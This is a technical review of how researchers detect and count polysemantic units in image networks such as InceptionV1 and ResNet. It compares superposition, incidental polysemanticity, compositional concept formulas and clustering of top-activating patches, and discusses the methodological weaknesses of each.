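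Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret. For example, a weight of +0.5 might connect a unit in mixed4d that responds to dogs and cars to a later unit that responds to cats and cars. The link from cars to cars makes sense, but the same weight also links dogs to cats, dogs to cars and cars to cats. Training can't set these four connections separately, and a researcher can't tell which of them the weight is there for. If each unit has five meanings, one weight makes 25 connections, and a chain of three units gives 125 combinations. Interpreting weights relies on knowing what the input units detect, so it works best where few units are polysemantic.

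Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change, but they report no such experiment on the car circuit. In 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* described superposition as apparently prevalent from mixed4a to mixed4e, though its main subject was how the parallel branches of the later layers specialize.

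### Whether the sharing could be an accident

A network can also develop mixed units when it has more units than it needs. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show this with theory and toy experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and present it as a second cause that can operate alongside a shortage of units. Weights are random before training, so one unit may by chance be the most correlated with two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both connections. They say that regularization, a penalty added during training to discourage large weights or activations, and noise in the units can lead to this.

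*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, gives the details. The toy network has $n$ features and $m$ hidden neurons, with $m$ at least as large as $n$. It receives one feature at a time, and its output should reproduce the input:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(WW^\top x)$$

Row $W_i$ of the matrix holds the weights between feature $i$ and the hidden neurons. Training also applies an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the hidden activations. The penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, while the benefit of representing the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. A weight therefore grows if its size is above

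$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

and shrinks if it is below. As $W_i$ concentrates in fewer neurons, the threshold rises, until normally one neuron is left for each feature.

Two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out with the same strongest neuron. If their weights to it have the same sign, each feature partly activates the other's output, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, as they are half the time, both can stay. One feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU tells them apart. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

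$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of sizes matched the formula fairly well. The number falls slowly as the network grows, and accidental sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons is about the square of the number of features.

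This exact mechanism can't explain 4e:55. Each unit in InceptionV1 has its own ReLU, so its activation can't be negative, and cats and cars both excite 4e:55. In the toy network, that would be a same-sign collision, which training tends to remove. *Incidental polysemanticity* says that networks today rarely use L1 regularization, and suggests that sharing could be harmless for another reason, for instance if two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is present.

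That reason is close to the condition Olah and colleagues gave for superposition. In the discussion under the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together in training. Someone replying for the project agreed that the result was sensitive to this, but thought it fairly realistic to assume that features rarely appear together, since this is true of most unrelated pairs. If so, finding that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph would not favour either explanation.

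The car circuit shows that the network can detect cars separately from dogs. But the toy network also starts with pure inputs and mixes them in the next layer, much as InceptionV1 does between mixed4c and mixed4d. One traced circuit can't show whether the mixing was useful or just left over from the random starting weights.

The car signal goes to several dog units, which is some evidence against the toy mechanism, where each feature normally ends up in one neuron, but not against accidental sharing in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes another hypothesis, in which noise during training leads a network to store features redundantly. One source of this noise is dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Dropout encourages a network to store a car signal in several places, and the copies may land on units that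 already respond to something else.

Researchers would have to train more networks to tell the two explanations apart. If cars and dogs share neurons because mixed4d has too few units, widening the layer should eventually separate them. Some accidental sharing should survive even with many spare units. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an intervention on a single neuron that takes less computation. Researchers would duplicate the neuron, halve each copy's outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same total, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and train for a few more steps. If the sharing was accidental, the copies might drift apart until each represents one of the features. The report leaves open whether anyone could distinguish the two kinds of sharing from the finished network alone.

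### Polysemanticity without superposition

A small example shows how a layer can have polysemantic units without storing more features than it has units. Suppose two units have a resting activation of 1 and receive signals from dogs, $d$, and cars, $r$:

$$a_1 = 1 + d + r, \qquad a_2 = 1 + d - r$$

Unit 1 rises to 2 for a dog and also for a car, so it is polysemantic. But the two units represent only two features, whose directions, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are at right angles. A later layer can recover both features exactly, as $d = (a_1+a_2)/2 - 1$ and $r = (a_1-a_2)/2$, even when a dog and a car appear together. The condition about rare combinations therefore doesn't apply.

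*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by feature directions rather than individual neurons. The directions must overlap, and a specified type of decoder must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder matters because, when two rare features share a single dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover almost all the variation in both, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. According to the survey, polysemantic responses alone aren't enough to identify the source of the mixing. Black and colleagues likewise treat superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

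If a layer represents more features than it has units, each along some direction, at least one unit must take part in representing two of them. But those two features might be closely related, such as curves at slightly different angles, and the unit would then be multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

By this definition, the car circuit is good evidence that units in mixed4d share features, but only suggestive evidence of superposition. Showing that the layer stores more features than its 528 units would require a count of the features, which no single circuit provides.

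### Mixed units in the first five layers

Early layers should be easier to read, since they have fewer and simpler inputs. The group that found the car circuit sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families by looking at synthetic images, the photographs that activated each unit most, its incoming weights and its use in the next layer. They spent only a few minutes on many of the units, and they describe the families as ad hoc, with some probably real and others just convenient.

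In conv2d0, most units detect either colour contrast or Gabor patterns, which are small patches of light and dark stripes. The units in conv2d1 are 1×1 filters, so each has one weight from each of the 64 channels below. Some detect an edge regardless of which side is dark, because they have positive weights from pairs of Gabor detectors with dark and light reversed. These units respond to two patterns but are not polysemantic, because both patterns are edges in the same orientation. By conv2d2, about a quarter of the units detect lines.

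The taxonomy works less well in mixed3b, the last and largest of the five layers. This layer contains boundary detectors, curves, spirals and rough head detectors, but also many units with no simple description. Some appear to be early steps toward detecting particular animal body parts, but also respond to many other stimuli. The researchers found these units frustrating to classify. They may be polysemantic, or they may detect some intermediate pattern that people have no name for, and the taxonomy doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

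Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* took some of these units apart with sparse autoencoders. Gorton examined photographs from ten bands of activation, so the descriptions don't rest only on the strongest responses. Three of the examples show what early units can mix:

| Unit | Description as a single unit | What the autoencoder separated |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1:44 | uncategorized in the hand taxonomy | brightness gradients at several angles; colour contrast; Gabor patterns |
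| mixed3b:376 | boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | boundaries in general; boundaries with fur, in the same orientation |
| mixed3b:359 | curves in two very different orientations | one curve; the other curve; both curves |

Unit 44 is the clearest mixture of the three. It has no identified function in the taxonomy, even though it has only 64 incoming weights. Unit 376 is a doubtful case because a boundary with fur on one side is still a boundary. By the definition used for the dog-head unit, unit 376 is probably multifaceted.

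The makers of the taxonomy had already found unit 359 suspicious, and Gorton studied it further. The autoencoder split it into two single curves but also kept a direction for the double curve, which Gorton suspected was an error. In two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on total activation, the response along the double-curve direction became weaker and those along the single-curve directions became stronger. If the two curves usually appeared together, one direction for both would incur a smaller penalty. The change therefore suggests that they mostly appear separately, and that the unit has two causes. These causes may be related, since both are curves, but the activation of unit 359 alone doesn't show which way an edge bends, so a later unit that depends on this needs other inputs.

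Gorton expects these examples to be representative but does not claim to have shown it. The main autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one branch of each layer, and a later experiment on all of mixed3b found that many features probably extend across branches. The decompositions of units 376 and 359 may therefore leave out the parts of their features that lie in other branches.

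## Random samples of units checked by hand against labelled concepts

Estimating how common polysemantic units are requires drawing units at random and judging them all in the same way. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 and judged 31% of the units polysemantic. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, inspected units in the same kind of network and judged about 85% polysemantic. Much of the gap arises because the two groups looked at different amounts of each unit's activity.

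### Matching a unit to one concept

Both surveys build on a labelling method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. It needs photographs in which people have outlined and named what each region shows. The names cover objects, parts of objects, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit the method goes as follows:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
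2. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph by interpolating between the cells.
3. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all photographs, and mark those positions.
4. Compare the marked area with the area of every labelled concept, and pick the concept that overlaps best.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union. If $M_k$ is the set of pixels marked for unit $k$, and $C$ the set of pixels that people labelled with a concept, then

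$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, C) = \frac{|M_k \cap C|}{|M_k \cup C|}$$

Both sets span the whole collection of photographs, so a concept scores well only if the unit responds to most of the concept's area and to little else. Bau and colleagues used the scores partly to test whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, and concluded in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that they are.

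Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, of which 50 lie on cats, 30 on cars and 20 on other things. The photographs contain 150 cat pixels and 100 car pixels in total. "Cat" then scores 50/(100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25, and "car" scores 30/(100 + 100 − 30) ≈ 0.18. The method labels the unit "cat" and omits the cars.

A single label can also be too narrow. When Mu and Andreas ran this version of the method on the 512 units of their layer, 15 units got the label "pool table" and 12 got "house". Fifteen pool-table detectors seems like too many for a network that has to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Unit 106 got the label "bullring", but it responds to most kinds of sports field.

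### Formulas of several concepts

Mu and Andreas replaced the single concept with a logical formula. In the invented example, the formula "cat OR car" covers the pixels of both concepts. If 60 of the 150 cat pixels belong to black cats, and the unit ignores those, "AND NOT black" removes them and improves the score again:

| Description | Pixels in both areas | Pixels in either area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
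| cat | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| car | 30 | 170 | 0.18 |
| cat OR car | 80 | 270 | 0.30 |
| (cat AND NOT black) OR car | 80 | 210 | 0.38 |

The vocabulary had 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts and colours), enough to form about 12 billion formulas of just three concepts. That was too many to score, so the program used a beam search. It scored the single concepts and kept the best ones. It then extended each of these with every concept in the vocabulary, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, scored the results and kept the best ten. It repeated this step until the formulas had ten concepts.

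The network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The labelled photographs of scenes came from ADE20k. The mean intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little.

These scores are low partly because each unit marks only 0.5% of all pixels by construction. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel falls on it. An IoU of 0.1 is also far above chance, since a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.005 with that concept.

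But a low score makes it easy for further concepts to join the formula. Take a concept that doesn't overlap with those already there, and let the unit mark $i$ of its pixels and leave $e$ unmarked. Adding the concept with OR raises the score whenever

$$\frac{i}{e} > \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{current}}$$

With a current IoU of 0.08, the formula can name a concept even if the unit marks only about 7% of the concept's area. That is about 15 times the average rate of 0.5%, so it is unlikely to be an accident for a common concept. For a rare concept, a few photographs could produce that much overlap.

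### The count of 128 units

A formula with OR in it says nothing about whether its concepts are related. For that, Mu and Andreas drew 128 of the 512 units at random and inspected them along with their ten-concept formulas. They sorted the units into four groups:

- 50 respond to one visual property, and the words in the formula are related as well, such as different names for towers or bathrooms.
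- 28 respond to one visual property, although the words have no obvious connection.
- 10 respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept. One has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".
- 40 respond to at least some unrelated concepts, which is how Mu and Andreas define a polysemantic unit.

Forty of the 128 sampled units is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 40% from sampling error alone. The interval for this particular layer is slightly narrower, about 25 to 39%, because the sample includes a quarter of its units.

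An appendix goes through units 0 to 39 in order, so the examples were not chosen for being interesting. At least 13 of the 40 are hand-labelled "polysemantic", which is consistent with the larger sample. The table shows some units with that label and some without it.

| Unit | Best formula with up to three concepts | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | polysemantic: dining rooms, fire escapes, others |
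| 21 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |
| 16 | indoor ice rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym | polysemantic: gyms, windmills, other |
| 4 | courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom | polysemantic: columns, chandeliers |
| 27 | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct | one property: dome-like things |
| 5 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | one property: debris |
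| 32 | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | one property: red things |

Someone with only the formulas would probably have sorted these units differently. Unit 4 counts as polysemantic because it responds to both columns and chandeliers, even though a courthouse, a throne room and a ballroom are all grand buildings or rooms. Mu and Andreas saw a dome-like shape in what activates unit 27, although a cockpit, a wave and a viaduct seem to have nothing in common. For unit 16, the first three concepts are all sports halls, and the fourth is "windmill".

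The vocabulary does contain the word "red", which was the best single concept for unit 32, with an IoU of 0.045. The search replaced it with a combination of three red things, which scores 0.058. "Red" is more accurate, but it presumably overlaps less because a great many red pixels don't activate the unit.

The count is also rather strict, because one unrelated concept is enough for a unit to count as polysemantic. For example, the hand labels for units 11 and 31 are "people/others" and "pool tables/others". A unit that responds mostly to people and occasionally to something else counts the same as one that responds equally to both.

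### When unrelated words share a visual property

The unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is the clearest example of why polysemantic units shouldn't be counted from the words alone. Mu and Andreas judged that it detects vertical rails. Cradles have bars, fire escapes have railings, and the photographs of buses presumably showed something similar. The vocabulary has no word for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them.

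The result depends a good deal on this kind of judgement. For 28 of the 128 units, the words are unrelated, but Mu and Andreas saw a shared visual property. Rejecting all 28 properties would raise the count to 68 polysemantic units, or 53%. A more generous judge might count fewer units as polysemantic. For example, the ten-concept formula for unit 21 adds "garage door" to bookcases and fire stations, and all three can look like a grid of upright rectangles. But this explanation, like the one for the turtle and the scuba diver, is a conjecture made after seeing the list.

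Mu and Andreas don't report how many people judged each unit or how often those people agreed. The interval of 24 to 40% reflects only sampling error and doesn't include the additional uncertainty about the judgements.

They did test some of the formulas by changing photographs. Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street could change the network's answer to "fire escape", depending on the cradle's size and position. One unit that contributes to the category "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor quite reliably changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake. So at least some concepts in the formulas affect the network's answers, rather than just occurring alongside something else that does.

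However, the test can't distinguish a unit that detects rails from one that detects cradles and fire escapes separately. In both cases, a cradle should push the network towards "fire escape". Organ pipes or prison bars would be more informative, because they have vertical rails but are neither cradles nor fire escapes.

### Starting from the concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from a concept and asked which filters are needed to represent it. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), the method learns one weight per filter for each concept. A second version allows only a few filters to have nonzero weights, and Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 filters for object concepts.

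If concepts need that many filters, some filters have to serve more than one concept. A hundred concepts with 16 filters each would need 1,600 filters without sharing, so in a layer of 256 the average filter would serve about six concepts. Mu and Andreas cite Fong and Vedaldi for the finding that few units detect more than ten concepts. They think their own scores support this, because the scores hardly rise beyond ten concepts.

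But a filter that helps to represent four labelled concepts, such as wheels, cars, lorries and car parks, may well detect only wheels. These numbers roughly show how much concepts share filters, but someone still has to judge which of the concepts that share a filter are unrelated.

### What happens below the strongest responses

The labels discussed so far describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues took the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, they searched for the best formula with up to three concepts. They then inspected 128 random units by hand, as Mu and Andreas had done.

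A unit was counted as not polysemantic only if the labels for all five of its activation ranges were related. About 15% of units passed, including unit 455, which responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368 failed because its labels in different ranges include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

The share would have risen even if weak responses were no more mixed than strong ones, because a unit now has five chances to fail. If each range had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, and the ranges were independent, the share of units that fail at least once would be

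$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84$$

The close match with 85% is partly a coincidence, because the ranges of one unit are not independent, the formulas were shorter, and the labels also had to agree across ranges. Still, the calculation shows that 85% does not by itself imply that weaker responses are unusually mixed. Using more ranges also gives more chances to find something unrelated. With ten or fifteen ranges instead of five, most labels were repeats, but up to 30% were new.

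Many of the weakest responses have no meaningful label. La Rosa and colleagues found that the formulas for the lowest range were mostly lists of colours or very general things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and that the same few formulas recurred across many units. When they ran the search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, they got formulas of this kind for every range. They call a range with such a default label unspecialized.

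| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of units in which it is unspecialized | Predictions that change when it is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The least meaningful range has the highest IoU because large areas overlap by chance. If a range covers half of all pixels and a list of colours independently covers half, they share a quarter of the pixels and together cover three quarters, so their IoU is 0.33. IoUs are therefore comparable only between ranges of similar size.

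La Rosa and colleagues don't state how they treated default labels in the hand count, but they can't have counted them as unrelated every time. The lowest range was unspecialized in 93% of units, so at most about 7% could have passed under that rule, but 15% did. Some of the 85% that failed may still have failed because of a default label. La Rosa and colleagues warn in a footnote that the evaluation is subjective and the numbers are only an indication.

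Whether weak responses should count depends partly on whether they affect the network's predictions. The last column of the table is evidence that they do. Erasing the activations in any one range changed about 10 to 14% of predictions, and erasing only the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. This is plausible because a ResNet averages each unit's activations over all positions before it classifies the image, so an activation of 2 at twenty positions has the same effect as an activation of 20 at two positions.

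But the lowest range, which is nearly always unspecialized, also changes 9.7% of the predictions. So the network can depend on a range of activations that represents no concept. The top 0.5% also has its effect through very few positions, while the weak ranges presumably cover far more.

Some weak responses may only be the surroundings of strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that lower activation ranges tend to pick up things, such as the sky or a building, that surround the object that excites the unit most. Part of this must come from enlarging the activation maps. Interpolating between a cell with a high activation and a neighbour with a low one creates a band of intermediate values around every peak, and whatever the photograph shows in that band contributes to the label of a middle range.

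A unit's weak response to a second concept is better evidence of a second meaning when the photographs don't also contain the first concept. Closets and windmills rarely appear in the same photograph, so unit 368 probably does respond to both. Streets and sky often appear together, so a unit with "street" in its top activation range and "sky" in a lower one may have just one meaning. The published share of 85% does not distinguish between these two kinds of case.

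### Later checks on the formulas

Two more recent papers examine how reliable the formulas are, which affects how far the 31% and 85% figures can be trusted. Their main results don't include a new hand count, so those figures haven't been revised.

One possible problem is the beam search, which can discard a concept early on that would have been useful later. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to get the best formula for certain. They rewrite the score as

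$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{|M_k| + E}$$

where $I$ is the number of marked pixels that the formula covers and $E$ the number of unmarked pixels that it covers. From these quantities the program calculates the best score that an unfinished formula could still reach. It drops the formula if another one is already sure to do better.

With formulas of up to three concepts, the exact search chose a different formula from the beam search for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. For the affected ResNet units, the exact search raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077.

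Sometimes the beam search and the exact search chose the same concepts but combined them differently. In one case the beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The photographs contain no ball pits in dining rooms, and the exact search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". A judge who thinks ball pits and flowers are unrelated would call the unit polysemantic under either formula. More often, the two searches chose different concepts. The beam search has more chances to go wrong with ten concepts, as in the 2020 survey, and the exact search hasn't been tried at that length.

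The vocabulary matters more. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user supply any list of concepts and have a separate segmentation model mark them in the photographs. They first kept the ADE20k vocabulary and compared the formulas from the model's labels with those from human labels. The two sets of formulas shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". In others, the unit responded to a pattern that had no name in the vocabulary, as with the vertical rails.

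One of their examples is unit 1, which seemed to respond to shop windows. Their list of concepts did not include shop windows, so the formula contained brand names and trade names instead. When they added shop windows to the list, the formula included the new concept and the IoU rose. The 2020 vocabulary already had "shop window", and Mu and Andreas got that label for a unit with the same number. The same unit can therefore look like a detector of lettering or of shop fronts, depending on which concepts are available.

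The photographs also have to suit the network. La Rosa and Gilpin used photographs of ordinary scenes to label units in a network trained only to tell bird species apart. The best match for one unit was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, several times the average in the scene network. The unit did respond to pool tables, but the network's training had not involved them. If someone counted the unit's responses to pool tables and birds as two meanings, one of the two would come from the choice of photographs.

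In the same study, 100 people rated how many of the concepts in a formula they could find in the regions that activated the unit, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average for the scene network was 3.5, both with human labels and with the segmentation model. People evidently could not find some of the listed concepts. An unrelated word in a formula may therefore be a second meaning, a clumsy name for the first meaning, or a mistake.

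The formulas also leave most of a unit's activity undescribed. For the top 0.5% of activations, La Rosa and colleagues found that three-concept formulas covered on average only 15% of the marked area. In 86% of the photographs where a unit responded this strongly, the formula did not match any part of the response. The 31% figure could therefore be too low, if the undescribed part contains further unrelated things, or too high, if it contains photographs that would have helped a judge see what the listed concepts have in common.

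Both hand counts cover only the last layer before the classifier's output, in a network trained on scenes rather than on ImageNet. Mu and Andreas list the other layers among their open questions. La Rosa and colleagues also ran their search on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but did not repeat the hand count. Three-concept formulas for its strongest responses had a mean IoU of 0.05, against 0.08 for the scene network, so anyone checking its units by hand would start from even poorer descriptions.

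## Automatic clustering of the patches that activate a unit

Sorting a unit's photographs by hand is slow, and the 31% that Mu and Andreas found rests on only 128 units. A clustering program can sort the photographs for every unit in a layer. Several groups have used one since 2023, with much the same recipe:

1. Collect the photographs, or patches of photographs, that activate the unit most.
2. Turn each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar patches get similar lists.
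3. Group the embeddings into clusters.
4. Call the unit polysemantic if the clusters differ in meaning.

Nguyen and colleagues already followed the first three steps in their 2016 facet clustering, but they used the clusters as starting points for synthetic images. In most of the later papers, the goal is to split a unit into purer parts, and the reported cases of polysemanticity are largely by-products. Every step involves a choice, and these choices can change whether a unit is classified as pure or polysemantic.

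### What makes two patches similar

One option is to describe each photograph by the activations of the unit's own layer. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues did this for InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). They studied Mixed 7b, a layer of 2,048 units near the output. They ran 130 random photographs from each ImageNet category through the network and averaged each unit's activation over its map, so each photograph became a list of 2,048 averages. For each unit, they then compared the 100 photographs with the highest average.

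But such a list describes everything in the photograph, including things that don't affect the unit. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) give the example of a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make the lists differ without affecting the unit. A common category can also dominate the clustering. Many of the top photographs for unit 143 of their ResNet-50 show custard apples, and clustering by activations put the custard apples in one cluster and everything else in the other.

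To avoid this, Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to find the region of each photograph responsible for the unit's activation and cropped the photograph to that region. They then embedded the crops with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Similarity between CLIP embeddings therefore depends partly on captions, and CLIP tends to separate things that have different names. For example, unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in the ears of dogs and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs in one cluster and the windmills in the other, so the unit looks polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues count this as a drawback of using CLIP to evaluate units.

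A third kind of embedding records what the unit received from the layer below. For unit $k$, the contribution of unit $i$ in that layer is

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

its activation times the effect that a small change in it would have on unit $k$. Take the invented cat-and-car unit again, with activation $\max(0,\,2c+2r-1)$. A cat face gives the contributions (2, 0) and a car front gives (0, 2), so the two kinds of photograph end up far apart even though the unit's output is 1 for both. *DUNE* uses nearly the same quantity, the weight times the incoming activation.

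Clustering patches by contributions reflects the network's computation more closely than clustering them by CLIP embeddings. But it should also split the patches for InceptionV1's dog-head unit into two clusters, because that unit has mirrored pathways. A person therefore still has to decide whether the things that activate a unit are related.

### How many clusters there are

Dreyer and colleagues used k-means to divide each unit's 100 crops into two clusters. They then subtracted the average distance between crops in the same cluster from the average distance between crops in different clusters, and took a large difference as a sign of polysemanticity.

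The difference is likely to be above zero even for a pure unit. Suppose a unit responds to balls, and its patches differ only in the size of the ball, spread evenly from 0 to 1. K-means splits the range in the middle. Two balls from the same half then differ by 1/6 on average and two from different halves by 1/2, although the range has no gap. CLIP's space has hundreds of dimensions, so a split along one of them adds much less to the difference, though still some. It is therefore unsurprising that clustering brought the crops closer together for most units. Judging whether a unit is polysemantic depends on how large the difference is, and Dreyer and colleagues set no cut-off. When they asked for three, four or five clusters, the distance between clusters often fell, which they read as a sign that most units are fairly pure.

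O'Mahony and colleagues let a distance threshold decide the number. Their program starts with every photograph as its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, a rule called Ward linkage. The record of these mergers is a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each fork gives the distance at which two clusters merged. A horizontal cut through the tree then gives the clusters. For two of their units, they report how the number depends on the height of the cut:

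| Height of the cut | Unit 35 (apples, sports, nets) | Unit 1 (underwater scenes, scuba divers) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (their choice) | 3 clusters | 2 clusters |
| about 16 to 17 | 2 clusters | 2 clusters |
| about 17 to 28 | 2 clusters | 1 cluster |

A cut at 20 would separate apples from sports and keep the underwater scenes together, as most people would expect. A cut at 15 also splits the underwater unit. O'Mahony and colleagues say that this unit's two themes are not entirely different, and present the adjustable threshold as a way to find concepts as fine or as coarse as the user wants. That is reasonable for finding concepts, but it is a problem for counting polysemantic units, because we can tell which threshold gives the sensible answer for these two units only after looking at the photographs.

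The threshold also depends on the number of photographs. In the usual form of Ward linkage, clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ merge at the height

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2\,|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}}\;\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert.$$

If a unit's list holds 50 photographs of cats and 50 of cars, and the centres of the two groups are 3 apart, the groups merge at a height of about 21, so a cut at 15 keeps them separate. With 90 cats and 10 cars, they merge at about 13, and the same cut gives a single cluster. With 180 cats and 20 cars, they merge at 18, and the cut separates them again. Doubling the number of photographs can therefore change a unit's classification from pure to polysemantic, even if the mix of subjects stays the same.

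After cutting the tree, O'Mahony and colleagues ran k-means with the resulting number of clusters, removed photographs unlike the rest of their cluster, and dropped clusters with fewer than five photographs left. This filtering removed the nets in unit 35, which dominated only three images, and left just 52 of the unit's top 100 photographs. The description "apples and sports" therefore covers about half of the 100.

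*DUNE* instead uses HDBSCAN, a program that looks for dense groups of points and can leave stray points out. HDBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, but it does need a minimum cluster size, which *DUNE* normally set to 1,000. In its main experiments, *DUNE* sampled two positions from each of ImageNet's training photographs and kept the 400,000 that activated a unit most, roughly 15% of the sampled positions, whereas O'Mahony and colleagues kept only 100 of 130,000 photographs, or less than 0.1%.

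In one experiment *DUNE* split 673 of the layer's 768 units, or 88%. *DUNE* adjusts the length of the list or the minimum cluster size until the total number of parts matches the size of the method it is being compared with, and a smaller minimum gives more clusters and more parts. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how many units are polysemantic. Although the number of clusters depends on these settings, the clusters do reflect something real in the network, because splitting the units' weights at random gave much less coherent parts, and three repeated runs of the clustering gave similar parts.

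### Captions instead of clusters

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that describes units without clustering their top images. One model captions each of a unit's top images and crops, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarizes what most of the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate. The method runs these pictures through the original network and favours the candidate whose pictures rank highest by the unit's activation and most resemble the unit's top images.

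The generated pictures are useful because they check a description against images that were not used to write it. But the method compares candidates only with one another, so it picks the best of five descriptions even when all five are poor. The summary is also based on what most captions share, which is a bad way to find a second meaning. For unit 193 in layer3 of a ResNet-50, which Bai and colleagues consider uninterpretable or polysemantic, the method produced a generic label along the lines of "patterned items".

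In a version for polysemantic units, the program keeps several of the best candidate labels and drops any whose CLIP similarity to a better one is above 0.81. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bai and colleagues compare descriptions that different people wrote for the same units of a ResNet-152 and find an average similarity of 0.79. The program would therefore often count two people's descriptions of one unit as two separate labels. However, the human descriptions are noisy, and some of the disagreement may come from units that really are polysemantic.

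### The reported cases

The table lists the main cases by network and layer. The "penultimate layer" in Dreyer and colleagues' ResNet-50 corresponds to layer4. They used weights from a newer training recipe, so their unit numbers may not match those in other studies of ResNet-50.

| Network and layer | Unit | What the clusters or labels show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, Mixed 7b | 5 | peacocks; vans | O'Mahony and colleagues |
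| InceptionV3, Mixed 7b | 27 | toilet paper rolls; faces of one dog breed | O'Mahony and colleagues |
| InceptionV3, Mixed 7b | 35 | apples; sports | O'Mahony and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 1929 | lipstick; boars | Dreyer and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 1506 | white spots on dark round objects; white spots on bird wings | Dreyer and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 1381 | printed letters; orcas | Dreyer and colleagues |
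| ResNet-50, layer4 | 915 | badgers; ketchup and mustard on hot dogs | Dreyer and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 916 | two dogs; bird wings | Dreyer and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 508 | polka dots; metal textures, mostly black and white | Bai and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 511 | parts of interiors, mostly black and white | Bai and colleagues |
| DINOv2, last layer | not numbered | dogs; violins; oceans | *DUNE* |

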